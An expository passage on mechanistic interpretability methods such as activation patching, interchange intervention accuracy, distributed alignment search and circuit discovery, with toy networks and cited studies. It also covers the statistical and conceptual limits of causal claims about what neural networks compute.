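In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network or algorithm on one input, the base, but give a variable the value it has on another input, the source. In a network, this is activation patching. Researchers also perform the same intervention on the algorithm to predict what the patched network should output if it runs that algorithm.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Take (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source:

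1. On the base, the algorithm has S = 4 and outputs 9.
2. On the source, it has S = 9 and outputs 15.
3. On the base with S set to 9, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. The experimenter patches the part of the network that might correspond to S and checks whether the output is 14.

Two networks can each compute the sum a + b + c by adding the values of two hidden neurons. In network P, the first neuron computes a + b and the second computes c. In network Q, the first computes a and the second computes b + c. The table shows what happens when the experimenter patches the first neuron of each network, always with (1, 3, 5) as the base input.

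| Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| (4, 3, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Patching from the source (4, 5, 6) shows that Q's first neuron doesn't correspond to S, but patching from (4, 3, 6) doesn't show this. With (4, 3, 6), b is the same in both inputs, so S changes only because a does, and Q's first neuron computes a. Patching Q's second neuron from (4, 5, 6) also gives 12, so neither neuron corresponds to S.

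In fact, nothing in Q's hidden layer corresponds to S. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 4) both give Q the hidden state (1, 8), but S is 4 for the first and 5 for the second, so no function of the hidden state can equal S on both inputs.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues compute it in full for the small task of checking whether two pairs of shapes are both equal or both unequal. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. A network they built by hand to run the obvious algorithm matches it on all of them. Most tasks have far too many inputs for this, so researchers test a sample.

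When the base and source are the same input, the patch changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. A network can therefore have perfect ordinary accuracy but a lower IIA, as Q does.

For a deterministic network, one mismatch refutes the claim that the algorithm is an exact abstraction under the chosen alignment. The same algorithm may still match another part of the network, or the same part in other coordinates. A score of 90% doesn't mean that the network runs the algorithm on 90% of inputs. The mismatches may all involve one kind of input, or every input may produce a mismatch with some sources. Some mismatches may be ordinary mistakes by the network, so researchers often test only inputs that it answers correctly.

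A score also needs a baseline, because the algorithm predicts no change on many pairs, and a patch with no effect passes all of them. If the variable is "yes" on half the inputs and "no" on the rest, two random inputs agree on it half the time, so a patch with no effect scores at least 50%. In the addition task, such a patch would pass only when a + b was the same in both inputs.

### Learning which subspace to patch

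A trained network may have no single neuron for S. Suppose network R has three hidden neurons that copy a, b and c, and outputs their total. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that behaves like S when patched. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the edit as rotating the activations, swapping some coordinates, and rotating back. The search goes as follows:

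1. Choose a place in the network and the number of coordinates that will stand for the variable.
2. Pick many pairs of base and source, and compute the algorithm's output for each interchange intervention.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the run continue.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's output moves towards the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
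5. Measure IIA on pairs left out of the training.

In network R, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 works. Patching along it from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) raises a + b from 4 to 9 and leaves a − b at −2, so the neurons become 3.5, 5.5 and 5. The output is 14, as predicted.

A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carried digit in two versions of a language model, on four-digit problems. After training on 1,024 pairs, the edit produced the predicted answer on 1.6% of 64 new pairs in one version of the model and 12.5% in the other. Accuracy was about as low on the pairs used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so the search never found a good subspace. This failure is weak evidence against carrying, because the information could be elsewhere or in a form that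 no rotation isolates.

A high IIA is harder to interpret than it looks, because the researcher chose the map for its high score. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

### A map that does the computing

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Without some such restriction, passing the test is almost no evidence that a network runs a given algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for edits whose values come from runs on other inputs.

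An absurd algorithm for adding three whole numbers shows how this can happen. It computes V = a × b, then outputs V + (a + b + c − a × b). Without edits, the products cancel and the answer is right. If we run it on the base input (1, 3, 5) but set V to 20, its value on the source input (4, 5, 6), the algorithm outputs 20 + 9 − 3 = 26.

Network R never multiplies, but a flexible map can make it pass the test. Let the map recode each hidden state as two items, the product V and a record of the whole input. Patching V then gives the code "20, with input (1, 3, 5)". No input has this code, since 1 × 3 is 3, so the map can decode it as any hidden state that no input produces, such as (1.5, 3.5, 21), which adds up to 26. Doing this for every possible patch gives an IIA of 100%, even though the map does all the multiplication.

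Sutter and colleagues' proof builds a map of this kind layer by layer. Its assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs share a hidden state in any layer.
- Every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

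Network Q is an exception because two of its inputs share a hidden state. Large models probably aren't exceptions for this reason. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states, if we ignore rounding.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on limited data can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this using reversible neural networks as maps. They started with a small network trained to compare two pairs of vectors, as in the shapes task. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate comparisons are hard to edit there. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, it was over 80% even when the network had random weights. For one algorithm, which stores the first vector, IIA stayed near 50% with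 every type of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it.

They then tested Pythia language models on naming the indirect object. The algorithm's single variable was the order in which the two names recur. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn this task, but non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size, including the smallest, with 31 million parameters.

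These models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Their failure makes the result more damaging. An untrained model can name the right person only after the edit, so the map must have learned at least part of the task from its own training examples.

### Several algorithms that pass

Even without such flexible maps, a network may match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of explaining a network, and neither gave a unique answer. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

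Researchers can look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the network's output without error, and several ways to read a given circuit as logic gates. The toy network where Y is the larger of M and B has both ambiguities. Either M or B alone is a sufficient circuit, and ordinary runs don't show whether Y is an "and" or an "or".

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and search for it in the network. When Méloux and colleagues did this, they found several algorithms with an IIA of 100%, and several places in the network that matched the same algorithm equally well.

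An edit to M shows whether Y is an "and" or an "or", but edits don't always show which algorithm a network runs. Three algorithms for adding three numbers differ in which two they add first, and network R passes the test for all three. The table uses the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6).

| Added first | Algorithm's prediction | Direction patched in R | Neurons after the patch | R's output |
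|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 14 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3.5, 5.5, 5 | 14 |
| b and c | 12 | (0, 1, 1)/√2 | 1, 4.5, 6.5 | 12 |
| a and c | 13 | (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 3, 3, 7 | 13 |

The match is perfect for every base and source, because patching along each direction changes the output by exactly the change in that sum. All three maps are rotations, so the objection to non-linear maps does not apply. R adds its three numbers in a single step, so its hidden layer does not add any two of them first.

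### Restricting the map

One reply to the non-linear objection is to allow only rotations, or only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found some evidence for this restriction in the largest Pythia model they tested. A complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. If a test measures something in the model, its scores should behave as the linear maps' scores did. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned some of the task.

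Researchers had a similar dispute over probes, which are classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. A more complex probe predicts better, but more of that accuracy may be due to the probe rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues note that the dispute remains unresolved. One partial remedy is to measure how much a probe can memorise, and researchers have also applied this to causal abstraction.

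The restriction is most harmful when a network encodes a variable non-linearly, because a test limited to single directions could then miss it even though the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

A linear map doesn't guarantee a genuine variable either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose a hidden layer contains two numbers. The first, g, is 1 for a masculine subject and −1 for a feminine one. The second, n, makes the next verb singular when it is positive. All the prompts have singular subjects, so n = 1. Under an absurd hypothesis, gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "The man is" but "The woman are".

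We can now describe the layer by g and q, where q = n − g. A masculine prompt has g = 1 and q = 0. Copying g = −1 from a feminine prompt while keeping q at 0 makes n equal to −1, and the verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet the network never uses gender to choose the verb. The edit changes the verb only because, in these coordinates, changing g holds n − g fixed, so n changes too.

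This resembles the patches that combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. But the direction that controls the verb isn't dormant, because the network uses it for plural subjects. Other tasks may also use gender. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a link whenever one direction separates the inputs into two tight enough groups and another controls the output. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions.

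They found the gender link in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. The same problem arose with a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether the ones digits produce a carry when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, replacing that variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a variable with this effect, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

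To check whether the model uses this variable, Sutter and colleagues moved activations within the two-dimensional plane the map had found. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along that diagonal didn't change the answer, while moving along the other changed it by ten. By contrast, for a genuine feature, the grammatical number of the subject, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produced its own answer. Deleting the plane lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Self-repair could hide some damage, as they acknowledge, but together the two checks make it unlikely that the model uses this variable to add. It may still compute a carry in some other form.

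A researcher who can train the network can skip the search. In interchange intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab describes, the researcher chooses in advance which neurons will stand for S, then trains the network to give the algorithm's answers both on ordinary inputs and under patching. The resulting explanation applies only to the newly trained network, not to one that already exists.

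### Testing on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues found that their non-linear maps generalised to new sentences that used the same names. But when they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so testing only on new sentences would have missed this weakness.

This reply requires little beyond extra data, but researchers have to decide in advance what counts as new. If the algorithm is supposed to work for any name, the test should use unseen names. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the network may run the algorithm even if the map has overfit the training set.

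Testing on held-out inputs doesn't expose every false match. The gender and carry edits still worked on held-out inputs, as did the MLP direction in GPT-2. Network R would pass the tests for all three orders of addition on any numbers. Held-out tests are good at catching maps that memorise, but finding a false link between directions takes other evidence, such as the effect of removing the variable.

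### Combining partial models

A network may use different algorithms on different inputs. Suppose it adds a and b first when c is small, and b and c first when c is large. Neither algorithm alone would score 100%, but together they could describe the network exactly.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for such divisions after DAS has found the best place for a variable. It builds a graph whose nodes are inputs and links two inputs if patching between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. It then searches for groups in which nearly every pair is linked. The algorithm works on the inputs in these groups, and the others need a different explanation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger similarly combine several simple causal models, each of which accounts for some of the inputs.

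The claim becomes more accurate but covers less. It can also become too easy to satisfy, because adding a new model whenever a pair fails can raise the score on any network, until there is almost one model per input. The rule that assigns inputs to models therefore has to be simple enough that we can apply it to new inputs and predict beforehand which of them will pass. We can do this with a rule like "the network adds b and c first when c is at least 10", but not with a list of the inputs that happened to pass.

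### Claiming an equivalence class

The last option is to accept that several algorithms pass and claim only what they have in common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating DAS as a test of a hypothesis under a specified family of interventions, so a result supports every hypothesis that makes the same predictions for that family. Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility of judging explanations only by how well they predict or control behaviour, but they add that anyone who wants a single explanation would need stricter criteria.

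How much information this loses depends on the class. For network R, the three orders of addition give the same output for any values of the hidden neurons, so leaving open which two numbers it adds first loses nothing that an edit to those neurons could reveal. By contrast, a researcher who had tested the toy network only on ordinary inputs could report "M and B" and "M or B" as equivalent, but couldn't use that result to predict what happens when M fails.

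## How far does a result reach beyond the cases tested?

Interchange intervention accuracy is calculated over the tested pairs, and a component's effect is usually an average over prompts. Both numbers depend on the choice of prompts and edits as well as on the network, so two researchers who choose differently can get different results without either making a mistake.

### Averaging over inputs and edits

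Asiaee writes this dependence into the estimand. Let D be the distribution from which an experimenter draws inputs, and Π the distribution from which they draw interventions. Each test runs the network on an input X under an intervention I and produces a score between 0 and 1. The estimand is

θ = the average of score(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

In the toy network whose output is the larger of M and B, we can score an edit 1 if it changes the output and 0 if it doesn't. Flipping M alone changes the output only when x = 0, while flipping both M and B always changes it.

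| Share of inputs with x = 1 | Share of edits that flip only M | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.82 |

The network is the same in every row, so a report that "editing this part changes the output 28% of the time" is incomplete without D and Π.

Asiaee applies this notation to two classes of claim. A fidelity claim holds that a simpler model, such as an algorithm or a pruned network, responds to interventions as the original does. Its score measures disagreement between the two models, and fidelity is 1 minus the average disagreement. A component-effect claim concerns the original network alone. For activation patching, the score is the recovery:

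Δ = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the network's behaviour score in that run. Values of Δ below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. Asiaee's simplest guarantees need these limits, but they can change the conclusion. If a patch recovers 0.2 on half of the prompts and −0.4 on the other half, the average is −0.1 without the limits and +0.1 with them. Asiaee considers the limits often acceptable because extreme values may come from unnatural states. But negative values can also come from normal behaviour, since some heads, such as GPT-2's negative name movers, normally push against the right answer.

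### Bounds that survive checking and adapting

If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains θ with probability at least 1 − δ:

observed average ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin of error is ±0.043. That confidence level no longer holds if the researcher checks the results as they arrive and stops once they look good, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result.

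Asiaee's intervals are anytime-valid, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ they contain θ at every sample size at once. The simplest version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at each sample size n, which adds up to δ across all sample sizes. This makes its interval wider, ±0.095 after 1,000 tests.

A more efficient version uses betting. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a proposed value of θ. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever holds 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore reject a value once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a confidence interval. These intervals shrink faster when scores vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments they reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

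The researcher may also want to concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail. Suppose Π consists of 90% edits of type A, which always pass, and 10% of type B, which always fail, so the true failure rate is 0.1. A researcher who tests equal numbers of each will see a failure rate of 0.5. To correct this, Asiaee weights each result by the edit's probability under Π divided by its probability under the researcher's sampling scheme. Type A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and type B a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted failure rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The method always draws some edits from Π itself, which keeps the weights from becoming too large.

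### Results for digits and GPT-2

Asiaee tested simplified versions of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In each test, every retained unit's activation had probability p of being replaced by its value on another image. One version kept the 256 of 512 units whose activations varied most. It agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests at p = 0.1 but only 68.9% at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, the betting method needed 64 tests to certify a fidelity of at least 90%, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. At p = 0.5, no simplified version reached 90%.

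Fidelity also depended on how Asiaee measured disagreement, but only for strong edits. At p = 0.5, it was 0.674 when he compared the chosen digits and 0.578 when he compared the output probabilities, and the two intervals didn't overlap. The intervals overlapped for p up to 0.2.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96–97% of the clean behaviour on average. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% for each circuit in fewer than 120 tests. The 3-head circuit recovered almost as much (96.4%) as the 13-head circuit (97.2%), so a high certified recovery is not evidence that a circuit is complete.

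Adaptive sampling needed more tests than ordinary sampling from Π in two comparisons. In a borderline case, certifying 90% fidelity took a median of 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling, and 1,708 and 3,800 with two adaptive schemes. Showing that a poor model's fidelity was below 70% took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling, and 118 and 201 with the adaptive schemes. Each median comes from only five runs.

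Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from asking whether it is the right one to estimate, and the method does only the first. If an edit works through a hidden pathway on every input in D, the method will still report success with very narrow intervals, without revealing the pathway.

### Reporting the largest of many effects

Researchers often test many components and report the largest effects, which can arise by chance. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads has any average effect on a task, but each head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit. With 100 prompts, each head's average has a standard error of 0.1 logits. If the errors are independent, about seven heads will have 95% intervals that exclude zero, and the largest average will typically be about 0.29 logits from zero. A paper that reported only that head would present a chance result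 almost three standard errors from zero. Under the same assumptions, the largest chance effect among the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers would be about 0.4 logits.

The Bonferroni correction, one of the remedies Asiaee suggests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of components. With 144 heads, each interval must extend 3.6 standard errors on either side instead of 2, so the interval around an average of 0.29 now includes zero. Under Hoeffding's inequality, an interval of ±0.05 requires 738 tests for a single component, but with the correction it requires 1,732 tests for each of 144 components.

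Another remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on a second set. A head chosen by luck has an expected effect of zero on the second set. Neither remedy shows that the result holds for other kinds of prompt, because both sets come from the same D.

### Circuits that change with the sample and the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

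- the size of the parts, such as heads or single neurons
- whether to edit nodes, edges or longer branches
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it

In a comparison of earlier circuit studies, each study differed from all the others in at least one choice. Scores from such studies estimate different quantities, so a higher score in one doesn't mean that it found a better circuit.

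Even with these choices fixed, the result depends on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's effect as a random variable that depends on the prompt and its corrupted partner. Circuit discovery estimates the mean of this variable for every edge and keeps the edges with the largest means. They repeated the process on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 resampled datasets, paraphrased prompts, and different corruptions and settings. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, they computed exact patching effects and found that even these varied widely between inputs. Fast gradient-based estimates added variation, and small changes in data or settings could produce very different circuits.

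An average effect can be measured precisely even when the effect varies widely between prompts. If a head's effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, the average over 10,000 prompts will usually fall between 0.08 and 0.12. But the effect is negative on 46% of prompts, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on the next prompt. Circuits are less stable than the averages used to build them, because an edge is included only if its score passes a cut-off, and a small change in score can add or remove it.

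Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the estimator. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves in steps from the corrupted input to the clean one and multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient of the score with respect to that activation. Suppose the score is the square of an activation that jumps from 0 to 1 near the start and stays there. The score changes by 1, but the gradient is 2 for almost the whole path, so the estimate is nearly 2. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step and adds up the results, which gives 1. On separate samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from CEAP overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

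Better estimates didn't remove the effect of wording. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. The existence of several equally good circuits for the same behaviour could explain low overlap, but not why the circuits group by template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers a task, since a task can appear in countless templates. Training models to have sparser connections didn't clearly help.

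They consider another kind of variation, extreme faithfulness values on some prompts, mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the change in the circuit's score between corrupted and clean inputs, divided by the same change in the full model. If the score changes by 0.72 in the circuit and 0.80 in the full model, the circuit is off by 10%. If the changes are 0.10 and 0.02, it is off by 400%, although the absolute error is 0.08 in both cases. The extreme values come largely from prompts on which the full model's score barely changes.

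### Random networks as controls

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, their analysis falsely detected brain activity. Méloux and colleagues use the term "dead salmon" for similar false positives in interpretability.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control, as the salmon did. Joshi and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic ratings of features' interpretability were high even for random structure. Causal tests can fail in the same way. Makelov and colleagues found the MLP direction after randomising the weights, and the non-linear maps made untrained models appear to run an algorithm.

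For this control, a researcher repeats the whole analysis on several randomised networks, including any search for the best component or direction. Repeating only the final measurement would not account for how much the search itself raises the score. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 randomised ones.

Beating random networks shows that the result depends on something training produced. It doesn't show that the researcher has described that thing correctly.

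### Carrying an effect to new prompts

Transportability is the theory of when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another, or can be recalculated for it. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed it in the early 2010s. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a medical example in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but prevent it in older ones.

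Suppose drinking raises the risk by 10 percentage points in the young and lowers it by 6 in the old. In a trial where 80% of people are young, the average effect is an increase of 6.8 points. In a town where 20% are young, it is a decrease of 2.8. The trial's average doesn't apply to the town, but its results by age group do:

effect in the new population = the sum, over groups, of (effect measured in the group) × (the group's share of the new population)

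This calculation is valid only if the effect within each group is the same in both populations. The trial must also have included every group, and researchers must know each group's share of the new population. To check the first condition, researchers draw a causal graph and mark each mechanism that may differ between the populations. The condition holds if, within each group, none of the marked differences affects the outcome under the intervention.

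A claim about new prompts has a large advantage over a medical claim about new patients, because the network's weights, and therefore its mechanisms, are the same for every prompt. Only the distribution of inputs differs. The difficulty is grouping prompts so that the average effect measured in each group also holds for new prompts in that group. If patching a head has an average effect of 2 logits on template A and 0.2 on template B, we can predict the average for any mixture of the two, provided that the new prompts within each template resemble those tested. These figures don't give the effect on template C, so we would need to run the experiment on C or have evidence that the network processes C in the same way as A.

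A claim about another network needs more support, because fine-tuning can change any weight and a larger model has different components altogether. The researcher would therefore have to mark every mechanism as possibly different. Joshi and colleagues attribute failures of model editing to unexamined transportability assumptions. They list as an open research question whether transportability theory can predict, before an edit is made, which prompts the edit will generalise to.

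### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers prefer to judge methods by their usefulness. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for choosing proxy tasks where success would bring an ultimate goal closer, and measuring progress by performance on those tasks. They would then not have to rely on scores such as reconstruction error, which are weak evidence of what a model has learned. On this view, a steering vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests is a success whether or not it corresponds to a unique variable in the network.

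Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite probes that were based on sparse autoencoder features and failed when the data changed.

The pragmatic view is sound when the proxy samples the cases that matter. If someone tests a filter on a random selection of the messages it will handle, statistics can bound its error rate regardless of how the filter works. The reply matters more when future cases will differ from those tested, or when the relevant failures are too rare to sample. Even then, as Joshi and colleagues accept, recovering a unique variable doesn't show that the model computes with it.

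### How papers word their results

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For each claim, they recorded the rung of Pearl's ladder that its method reaches and the rung its wording implies. They counted probing as association and patching as intervention. They counted words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as third-rung claims, and they didn't lower a claim's rung for hedging.

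The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human supervision. Of the 185 claims it could score, 99 (53.5%) were open to a stronger reading than their evidence supported. The 95% interval was 44–63%, after accounting for the grouping of claims within papers. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims with a fixed prompt. This time Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 41.9% of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement was 0.66 on the method's rung and 0.56 on the wording's rung. The second score is below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement on confidence was only 0.11. The main annotator gave larger gaps lower confidence ratings, but with so little agreement, this may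 reflect only how that model rates confidence.

The result also depends on how one interprets a few verbs. The survey's codebook places "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Most of the gaps were one rung, typically because a patching result was described as the discovery of "the" circuit. Patching gives exact counterfactuals about activations on a fixed input, so the problem with such wording is more often that it implies the circuit is unique than that it makes a claim on the wrong rung. Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the gap rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Several groups replicated the results of one paper whose wording went beyond its method.

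Teaching material can make stronger claims. In a chapter on interpretability, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says that patching "allows researchers to make definitive causal claims", and later describes it as a step towards "rigorous causal proof". "Definitive" is fair for one activation and one pair of prompts. But the book measures the share of the right answer's probability that a patch restores. This tests only whether the component is sufficient, not whether it is necessary, and the same chapter notes that models often implement an algorithm redundantly.
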